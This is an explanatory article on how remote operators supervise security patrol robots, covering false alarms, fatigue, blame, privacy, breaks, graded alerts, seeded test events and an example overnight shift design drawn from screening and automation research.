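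The trial ended after about a month. Airport spokesperson Ana Flores told 404 Media that the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Staff also found that it struggled to get through crowds, focus its camera on badges and provide reliable video, according to The Next Web's summary of a San Antonio Express-News report. The area was closed to the public, so the crowds may have been staff changing shifts.

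A robot that can't show a readable badge can make the response slower than having no robot, because someone still has to walk to the door. Digital Trends gives the K5's top speed as 3 miles an hour, about walking pace, and says it can't handle stairs. If the robot and an officer would each take three minutes to reach a door, and the officer sets out only after the robot fails, a robot that shows a readable badge half the time raises the average response from three minutes to 4.5 but halves the officers' trips. A robot that succeeds only one time in ten raises the average to 5.7 minutes, and officers avoid just a tenth of the trips.

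The airport has not published the robot's actual success rate, and a month is a short time to fix problems with a new machine. Knightscope's chief executive declined to answer 404 Media's questions about programmes that had ended, so only the airport's account is public. But with door alarms every day, staff had many chances to see whether the robot could do its job, and they could tell when a badge was out of focus.

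Their distrust was therefore probably warranted for this robot on this task. It would be less warranted if they extended it to a different robot searching for an intruder in an empty car park. That job involves no badges or crowds, so an employer would need to run a separate trial. Their judgement could also become outdated if the vendor fixes the camera, so the employer has reason to record what failed and under what conditions.

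### Guards who fear for their jobs

A guard may have reason to dislike a robot that works well, because the savings depend on leaving a guard post empty. PC Gamer's *A security robot has been hired to monitor a Texas airport's doors* (2024) reports that a San Antonio council member worried about robots replacing staff. According to 404 Media, Hyundai's push to put humanoid robots in car factories has led to rolling strikes at its Korean plants.

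For the security industry as a whole, the fear of being replaced looks exaggerated so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects guard employment to stay roughly flat until 2034, with more than 162,000 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who leave, according to The Next Web. Economist Enrique Lopezlira told the outlet that he did not expect robots to replace guards in the near term. But the fear may be well founded for a guard whose own night patrol is going to a robot, even if the industry employs as many people as before.

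The effects on monitoring described here are inferences. A guard who fears replacement might report every time the robot gets stuck but not mention an open door it found. The employer's records would then make the robot look worse than it is. The guard might also withhold local knowledge from the remote operator, such as which door the caterers prop open, so the operator would keep raising false alarms about it. A guard could do this without intending sabotage, because someone with plenty to do may see no reason to help a machine that could take over the job.

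Staff are likely to react differently to a robot that fills a vacant post than to one that replaces a guard. Where an employer can't find anyone for the night shift, a robot may spare the remaining guards some overtime. But guards who distrust the employer's promises may not believe that it will use robots only for vacant posts, and the robot's detection record is no evidence either way.

### Blame and unexplained alerts

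Operators may also worry that they will be blamed for the robot's mistakes. If the software labels an intruder as a cleaner and the operator accepts the label, a later review will show that the operator closed the alert. Operators can protect themselves by escalating any doubtful alert, even when they think the robot is probably right.

A simple calculation shows how far this could go. If p is the chance that an alert is real, an operator who only wants to avoid blame should pass it on when

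p > blame for a false call / (blame for a false call + blame for a missed event)

If the employer blames a missed intruder 100 times as harshly as an unnecessary phone call, the threshold for passing on an alert is 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. In the earlier example, nearly 2 percent of unfiltered alerts are real, so the operator would do best to pass on a typical alert without opening the video. Control room staff might take these calls as a sign of trust in the robot, when the operator is really avoiding the risk of overruling it.

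Fear of blame could also reduce reporting. An operator who missed something because the robot showed "all clear" may be reluctant to report it if the employer will treat the miss as carelessness. The vendor then doesn't learn about the fault, and the same thing can happen to the next operator. This is an inference about remote centres, and the effect will depend on how each employer reviews mistakes.

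Unexplained alerts make the problem worse. When an alert is labelled only "anomaly", the operator cannot tell whether the software has detected a person, a hot engine or a change in the light, and has to investigate from scratch or guess. Gallimore and colleagues argue that people trust the complex software in security robots less because they find it opaque. Marcu and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a security robot more when its intent was clear. But neither finding comes from a test of alerts in a control room, so the effect on operators' responses is uncertain.

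Operators also can't easily tell whether their distrust of unexplained alerts is warranted. Suppose 30 percent of a robot's "anomaly" alerts are real. An operator who never hears how the alerts turned out can't learn this, and may treat them like the false alarms from older software, even though they may deserve more trust.

### Employees who don't want to be recorded

Many people are uneasy about security robots because they don't know who is behind them. Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020 and showed them pictures of a Knightscope K5 in five public places, including an airport and a playground. The participants were members of the public rather than employees of a site with a robot. None was Black, and none had knowingly encountered a security robot. The interviews took place during large protests against police violence, which several participants mentioned.

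Participants often could not tell whether a robot was acting by itself or being controlled by an operator, and one described food delivery robots as "spooky" for this reason. They worried about errors when they imagined the robot in control, and about the person's aims when they imagined a person in control. Better software might reduce errors, but it would not stop an employer from using patrol video to find out who leaves early.

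Participants disagreed about whom to trust. Some preferred government agencies to private companies, which they thought cared mainly about profit, while another did not trust the local police with such robots. One participant was uncomfortable with an employer learning which shops they had visited. Facial recognition was a particular worry, though one participant thought it reasonable at a crowded concert but excessive on a campus. People were more comfortable when they understood why the robot was there.

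Some participants preferred the robot to a human guard. One woman said she would feel safer with a machine in a dark car park because it would have no bad intentions. Recording therefore does not make everyone distrust a robot, and some people accept it in return for feeling safer. But Marcu and colleagues also mention reports that women passengers and even security personnel at New York's LaGuardia airport found a Knightscope robot creepy.

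Concern about recording can be justified. *What the Watchbot Sees*, an article written while Huntington Park's police were using a Knightscope robot, reports that the robot kept its data for two weeks and that police could download it. The data could also help track people by the identifying number their phones broadcast. In San Antonio, a council member objected to the airport's robot over privacy and profiling, and Saenz replied that it was not for surveillance, according to Digital Trends. Employees can judge such a promise only if they know what the robot records, who can see it and how long the employer keeps it. Their distrust is warranted if the employer uses the video in ways it said it would not, even if the robot is accurate.

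Distrust of this kind could make employees less willing to use the robot or help it. One of Marcu's participants said they would try to avoid a security robot unless somebody was harassing them. Another had moved away from a cleaning robot in a Walmart because they were afraid it would malfunction. An employee who avoids a patrol robot will probably not use its intercom to report a broken lock. They also may not stop to show a badge, in which case the remote operator has to treat them as a possible intruder.

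No study described here measured whether employees behave this way, but a site can depend heavily on their goodwill. After the power cuts in the Caltrans pilot, patrols resumed only once yard staff recovered the robots. Staff who thought the robots were there to watch them might have been slower to help.

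## Design choices that keep monitoring effective

Remedies for tired, overloaded or overtrusting operators can work against one another. Filtering out false alarms gives operators even less to do on quiet nights, and more frequent requests for help from one robot leave its operator less time for the others. An employer therefore needs a combination that suits its sites. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from airport baggage screening, laboratory tasks and railways, and no published study seems to have tested any of them on professional operators of security robots.

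### Breaks and rotation

CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, quotes a European Union rule for airport screeners that is stricter than the schedules in most control rooms. Screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes off the task. At a checkpoint, they can swap with a colleague doing a different job, but CASRA notes that this is harder in a remote screening room. A remote robot centre would have the same difficulty, because nearly every job there involves a screen.

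*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study of 41 X-ray screeners at an international airport. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes, while the other kept to 20. To measure detection, the X-ray system inserted fake threat images among the real bags. In the longer sessions, detection held steady when the workload was low or average. When bags came quickly, screeners sped up and missed more threats as the session went on.

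Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider allowing 30 or 40 minutes. That seems reasonable for daytime work, but the study has two gaps that matter for robot patrols. Sessions averaged only 35 minutes, and screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so results near the hour mark come from people who felt able to continue. The analysis also covered only sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m.

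An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. When screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, but it did not fall at a slower pace.

Direct tests of breaks have been less encouraging. In a 2020 laboratory study, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, one group of professional screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, and another worked for an hour without stopping. Detection did not decline in either group, and breaks did not affect it, but the screeners who took them felt less distress. A study of novices also found no difference between ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks and breaks whenever people wanted them. Mackworth, however, found that short breaks restored performance on his clock task.

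Differences between the jobs may explain the disagreement. A screener always has another bag to examine, while somebody watching a clock or an empty fence has almost nothing to do. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a research review, also calls the findings on breaks apparently contradictory and suggests that differences between jobs may be the reason. It describes a risk index that combines the type and length of shift, the number of consecutive shifts, the time since the last break and the length of breaks. An index like this would suit a remote centre better than a single limit, because 40 minutes at the console is probably riskier on a fourth consecutive night than on a first afternoon.

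The evidence on shift length is weak. One monitoring company told Intersec that it caps shifts at nine hours because this gives the best results, but it published no figures. CPNI's *Control room design infographic*, which is official British guidance, advises avoiding both overwork and underwork.

Rotating operators requires extra staff. If operators spend 40 minutes of each hour at the console and 20 away from it, three people can keep two consoles running, with a handover at each console every 40 minutes.

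### Graded alerts that show the evidence

A yes-or-no alarm sounds the same for a fox as for an intruder. A likelihood alert also indicates how likely the event is to be real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alerts in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers. Colours or spoken messages indicated how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. The alerts helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload.

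In the earlier example of one robot with 102 alerts per shift, the software could grade each alert, marking it red if it would pass the stricter threshold, which has a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, and amber otherwise.

| Alert | Real alerts per shift | False alerts per shift | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1.6 | 10 | 14 percent |
| Amber | 0.3 | 90 | 0.3 percent |
| All alerts, ungraded | 1.9 | 100 | 2 percent |

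The operator can open about 12 red alerts promptly and find 85 percent of the events the software detected. The amber alerts can wait for a quiet moment. If the operator never opens them, grading gives the same result as raising the threshold, and an operator watching six such robots would miss nearly two real events per shift. A centre therefore needs a rule for when somebody must look at the amber alerts, or it should stop producing them.

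The grades can also mislead when the vendor moves the software to another site. In a yard with a tenth as many intruders, the same red alert would be real less than 2 percent of the time. The vendor should recalculate the grades for each site, though collecting enough data will take a long time where real events are few.

An alert can include a short clip and the reason for the alert, as well as a grade. With the clip, the operator doesn't have to search for the right camera, and the site control room can watch it too instead of relying on a phone call. The chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues support including a clip, since participants who could check alarms rarely stopped answering them.

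Showing the software's reason for an alert is more doubtful, because a label such as "employee, badge visible" can replace the operator's own check. Conklin and colleagues cite a study of analysts using AI in a working cyber security centre, which recommends showing people evidence rather than recommendations. They also warn that the reasoning an AI system displays often does not match how it reached its answer. It would be safer for the screen to show the clip first, mark what triggered the alert, and show the software's conclusion only after the operator has given theirs. This would add a few seconds per alert.

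A clip shows only part of the scene, so operators may need to see more. Schreibers and colleagues report guidance that operators should always be able to take manual control of a camera after an alarm, however automated the system is. For a patrol robot, that means giving the operator a button next to the clip to turn the camera or stop the robot.

### Seeded test events

Airports test screeners during ordinary work through threat image projection, which adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* explains that screeners then see a message saying whether they found or missed the fake item, or a different message if they raised an alarm when the machine had inserted nothing. The airport gets a detection rate, and screeners see more threats than they otherwise would.

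*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so showing them threats more often should counter the low-prevalence effect. A remote centre could do this with seeded test events, which are staged or inserted to check whether the people and the system detect them.

Laboratory results suggest that seeding makes people readier to report a target but not always better at recognising one. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search images for targets in two experiments. Targets appeared in 4 percent of the ordinary images, and adding images that always contained one raised the share to 44 percent. In the more realistic experiment, where the targets were faint shapes that stood in for tumours, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false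 alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. In the other, where the targets were letters, seeding increased the time people took to decide that an image was empty from 14 seconds to 23.

A security site may reasonably accept more false alarms in exchange for more detections. But slower decisions reduce the number of robots one operator can supervise. Only 13 people searched the images in both conditions of each experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

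Short bursts of practice may be a cheaper way to reduce missed targets. Chen and Howe describe a luggage experiment in which 2 percent of 1,000 images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of them with targets, and told participants how they had done. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, though false alarms rose. Two later studies, one with cervical-cancer screeners and the other with baggage screeners, also found improved sensitivity. The effect wears off within a few dozen images. At nine alerts an hour, that many images could take several hours of a patrol shift, but nobody has tested whether the effect lasts that long when images come so slowly.

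The test events also have to resemble what operators are looking for. In the research that Chen and Howe review, a frequently appearing water bottle did not help people find a rare gun. Staging an intruder at the fence every night is therefore unlikely to prepare an operator for smoke or an open hatch.

Results from CCTV are weaker. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007), in *Threat image projection in CCTV*, proposed inserting images during normal shifts because people who know they are in a test may concentrate harder. A later experiment in *Security Journal*, *CCTV*, tested inserted objects on 73 people who watched a 90-minute video from an industrial plant. One group saw general objects, another saw objects related to the behaviour they were looking for, and a control group saw none. The experiment found signs of better alertness, but the differences were not statistically significant.

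It would be hard to make real-looking events common by seeding alone. In the earlier example, six robots with the original software produce about 611 alerts per shift, of which 11 are real. Adding one test per hour, or eight per shift, raises the share of alerts worth reporting from 1.9 to 3.1 percent. Reaching the 44 percent in Chen and Howe's experiment would take about 460 tests, or nearly one a minute. With the better sensor, which produces a tenth as many false alarms, eight tests raise the share from 16 to 24 percent. Employers should therefore reduce false alarms first and use seeded tests mainly to measure detection.

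Remote centres have two practical ways to run these tests. They can replay a clip of an actor filmed earlier on the same route, which takes little work but tests only the operator. Or they can send an actor to the site, which also tests the camera and the detection software but takes more work and could end with somebody calling the police. The control room should be told about the actor in advance, and the operator should be told it is a test before calling the police.

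A replay can also hide a real event. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff screened a bag again after the machine had inserted an image into it. Operators should likewise have to look at the live feed as soon as a replay ends. They may also learn to recognise the actor, so the centre needs varied clips and should retire those they have seen.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

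Seeded tests show whether operators have stopped checking. Adaptive automation, which moves tasks between the machine and the person as conditions change, is meant to get them checking again.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 on a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. At first, participants caught few of the engine-monitoring software's failures. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, then returned it to the software. Participants in another group did so only if they had been monitoring the software poorly. Both groups then caught significantly more of the failures.

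A remote centre could copy this by having an operator watch one robot's video for ten minutes without alerts or labels. The software would keep running and send its alerts to a colleague. Afterwards, the operator could compare their findings with the software's. This would also give staff practice, which Gan and Gan's model suggests they need to cope when the software fails.

For those ten minutes the operator can supervise only one robot, so someone else has to supervise the other five. The exercise would also be dangerous if it began automatically during an incident. The 1996 experiment followed participants for less than an hour after the handback, and failures were far more frequent than on a patrol, so any interval chosen for a night shift is a guess.

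Conklin and colleagues propose cyber security software that handles routine alerts by itself but regularly sends a sample of them to a person. They argue that this would keep operators from trusting the software too much. They have not tested it, but checking the sample takes less time than ten minutes of continuous watching, and it would also help an employer find out what its filter dismisses.

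### Robots that ask for help

A robot that asks for help before it gets stuck gives the operator time to finish another task. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) presents a method for deciding when a robot should ask, based partly on how much its supervisor trusts it.

In their simulation, a robot arm on wheels collected objects from grocery shelves while a person watched through several cameras. The robot could try by itself or ask the person to take over with a joystick. If it tried, the person could let it continue or interrupt. Each attempt earned points:

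| What happened | Points |
| --- | --- |
| The robot tried, the person let it continue, and it succeeded | 3 |
| The robot asked for help | 1 |
| The robot tried and the person interrupted | 0 |
| The robot tried, the person let it continue, and it failed | −4 |

Suppose the robot succeeds with probability p. If the person is certain to let it try, the attempt is worth 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, points on average. Asking is worth one point, so the robot should try by itself only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

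A distrustful person may interrupt the robot. If p is the robot's chance of success and r is the probability that the person lets it continue, trying is worth r(7p − 4). If r is 70 percent, the robot needs a 78 percent chance of success before trying is better than asking. Mangalindan and colleagues' full method also considers how each choice affects later trust. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates whether trust is high or low from the task's difficulty, the person's actions and the results of earlier attempts.

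The trust-aware robot achieved better results than one that ignored trust. Most participants were more likely to interrupt when the model estimated their trust as low, particularly on difficult tasks. Mangalindan and colleagues also estimate that asking for help with a difficult task can increase trust, so a patrol robot's request for help at an awkward doorway need not look like a failure.

But the experiment had one robot per person, and a request always earned one point, no matter how busy the person was. When one operator oversees six robots, a request should earn less while an urgent alert is waiting, and the robot should stop somewhere safe until the operator is free. The method also covers only problems the robot can anticipate, so it doesn't help with intruders the robot misses.

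### Sensing whether the operator is alert

Railways have long checked that train drivers are awake by making them press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that drivers learn to respond automatically and can operate these devices correctly even when their vigilance and awareness have declined. Requiring robot operators to press a button to confirm that they are watching would probably have the same weakness. A seeded test is better because the operator has to look at the picture to pass it.

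Bosch and colleagues looked for body signals that would be harder to produce by habit. They tested fourteen professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real railway. Each drove, spent an hour on a tiring memory task, and then drove again. Heart-rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected in both settings. Brain activity, skin conductance, blink duration and the drivers' behaviour showed no clear fatigue pattern. Vibration and poor sensor connections caused problems on the railway.

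An employer would learn more from an operator's responses to test events than from the sensors, because a change in breathing is weak evidence of whether the operator will notice an intruder. The sensors might work better in a control room than on a train, since a control room doesn't shake, but Bosch and colleagues call their results preliminary.

Eye tracking gives a closer record of what operators do. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that records where a person looks while watching two robots, then prompts them to explain some of their shifts in gaze. Language models group these explanations into an "attention profile", which the person can correct. The long-term aim is for designers to adapt the robots' behaviour or the screen to each operator.

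The study had 12 participants without operating experience, each of whom watched eight minutes of recorded video of household robots. Zhou and colleagues calculated how strongly each activity attracted attention:

attraction score = share of gaze shifts to the other robot during an activity / share of time the activity took up

A score above 1 means the activity drew more glances than its duration would suggest. Fine gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below. If patrol operators divide their attention in the same way, they will tend to overlook a robot that has stopped, which may be the one that needs help. A remote centre could have the screen flag any unexpected stop, without eye tracking.

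The profiles need much more testing. People who watched the same type of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention, but agreement across all scenes was modest, so a profile may reflect the video as much as the person. Zhou and colleagues had participants talk aloud as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. One participant could not tell whether the tool had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Nobody has yet used a profile to change an interface.

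Conklin and colleagues propose estimating workload from the situation instead of from measurements of the person. Their design for submarines uses data such as depth, the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres to judge how busy the crew is. The software then decides whether to handle an alert itself, ask a person to check one step, request a full review or send the alert to experts on shore. A robot centre could estimate workload from the number of robots moving, alerts waiting and phone calls in progress.

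This would be less intrusive than measuring heartbeats, but it could hide alerts when a site is in most danger. An intruder could create a distraction to make the operator look busy. Conklin and colleagues try to prevent this by estimating danger separately from workload. When the crew is busy, they raise the threshold only for low-value alerts. They acknowledge that the link between their workload estimate and people's performance is still a hypothesis.

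The objection to monitoring operators with sensors is that employers can easily use a safety tool for discipline. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) propose sensors for air traffic controllers and similar staff, and acknowledge the fear that employers will use them to evaluate and remove people. They hope that gradual introduction and transparency will make sensing more acceptable. But transparency alone would not stop an employer from using data from a bad night to justify a dismissal. Participants in the Attune study also had privacy concerns, and its researchers recommend limiting access to the data, stating its purpose and deleting it after the calibration session.

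Those limits should be a minimum. In the EU, such monitoring can also trigger the AI Act's high-risk duties. Centres already record alerts, open feeds and response times, and body sensors have not been shown to predict missed intruders, so an employer has little reason to start with the sensors. Seeded tests also monitor staff, so the centre should tell operators how it will use the results and avoid punishing them for individual misses.

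### An overnight shift with six robots

One way to combine these choices is to have three operators share two consoles from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., with six robots assigned to each console. Each operator spends 40 minutes of every hour at a console and 20 away from it, for a total of five hours and 20 minutes of console time. This pattern needs 50% more labour than keeping two operators at their consoles all night.

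Each operator starts the night with 20 practice clips, half of which show a real event, and sees the correct answers. Before 2 a.m., each operator spends the first ten minutes of two 20-minute breaks watching one robot's video without alerts, then rests for the other ten. That robot's alerts still go to the console. The other breaks are free for rest, and operators do no screen work during breaks after 2 a.m.

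If each of six robots needs a minute of help after about nine minutes of patrol, helping them takes up 56 percent of the operator's time, according to the earlier queueing model. Keeping total workload below the 70 percent limit leaves 8.4 minutes an hour for alerts, enough for about 16 at 30 seconds each. The robots would send about 76 alerts an hour with the original detection software, but only about nine with the better sensor version, which leaves some room for tests and phone calls. The operator handles red alerts first and leaves amber ones until no red alert is open. If a console exceeds 16 alerts an hour on three nights in a week, the centre has to fix the software or remove a robot.

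One seeded test appears on each console at a random time every hour. Two more tests each night are mislabelled. One shows an intruder labelled "cleaner", and the other shows a harmless scene labelled "intruder". Once a month, an actor walks onto one of the sites. The system cancels a test if an urgent alert arrives or the operator is dealing with an incident.

Operators hand over the consoles often, so their handover notes have to be short. The notes list robots that have needed repeated help, alerts that are still open, people who are allowed on site, and any camera with a poor view. The outgoing operator should also write down anything they are unsure about. The incoming operator opens all six feeds before the outgoing operator leaves.

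Operators hand over some of their robots when a red alert has waited for 60 seconds or when one of them has a confirmed incident. The operator on a break returns and takes two robots from each of the other two operators, so all three have four. In the queueing model, this reduces the average wait for help from 43 to 21 seconds, and the share of time when two or more robots need the same operator from 27 to 11 percent. If an incident occupies one operator completely, their other robots go to a safe stopping place in an order agreed with the customers. The centre tells each site when its patrol stops, because the control room may want to send a guard.

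Calling the third operator back from a break won't help much if a network fault stops all 12 robots. In that case, the operators phone the sites first, then restart the robots, beginning with the site that has no guard. Anyone whose break is interrupted also needs another one later in the night, or a busy shift will leave everybody without rest.

| Element | What evidence supports | What is judgement |
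| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 minutes at the console | Daytime airport screening at low or average workload | Using the limit at night and with robots |
| Practice clips at the start | Bursts helped in image-screening experiments | The number of clips and how long the benefit lasts |
| Ten minutes without alerts | One flight-simulation experiment | Doing it twice a night, with video |
| Alert budget | Drone studies support a limit near 70 percent | The assumed time for each alert and each robot |
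| Red and amber alerts | A laboratory test of likelihood alerts | The thresholds and the order of work |
| Seeded tests | Airports use them to measure detection | One per hour, and any benefit to CCTV detection |
| Handover notes | None of the studies here tested them | All of it |
| Shedding robots | A queueing model and multi-robot experiments | The 60-second trigger and the order of stopping |

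A centre could try the pattern at one pair of consoles for a few months while another pair keeps its usual schedule. Both pairs would need the same seeded tests, and the sites they monitor should be about equally busy.

### Measures an employer can audit

The most useful measure is the share of seeded events that operators detect in each hour of the shift. It should include events the operator never opened, because leaving them out would hide a tendency to ignore alerts after too many false alarms. An employer should also ask how many harmless scenes operators reported, since an operator who reports everything will detect every seeded event.

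These figures take time to collect. One test per console per hour gives about 60 results for each hour of the night after a month with two consoles. If operators detect 80 percent of the tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 88 percent. Reliably showing a fall from 90 percent in the first hour to 75 percent in the last takes about 100 tests in each of those hours, or 50 nights. The hourly figures are therefore more suitable for judging the centre's schedule than for judging individuals. They would still be available sooner than results from the assessments every six to eight months that Schreibers and colleagues found in guidance for CCTV operators.

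Time to first look is the time between an alert arriving and the operator opening the right video. The employer should see the median and the slowest 5 percent of times, separately for red alerts and for busy hours. Even if the average is 20 seconds, one alert in 20 could wait four minutes. The log should also record how many robots were moving at the time of each alert. Operators can shorten the time to first look by opening every video immediately and barely watching it, so the employer should consider it together with the detection rate.

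The wrongly labelled tests measure how often operators confirm a wrong alert. Running two on each console every night gives the centre about 120 results a month, half for each type of mistake. To separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of the clip, the centre can show the same intruder to some operators labelled "cleaner" and to others labelled "unknown person". If 85 percent report the intruder under the neutral label and only 60 percent under the wrong one, the wrong label has led a quarter of operators to miss an intruder they would otherwise have reported.
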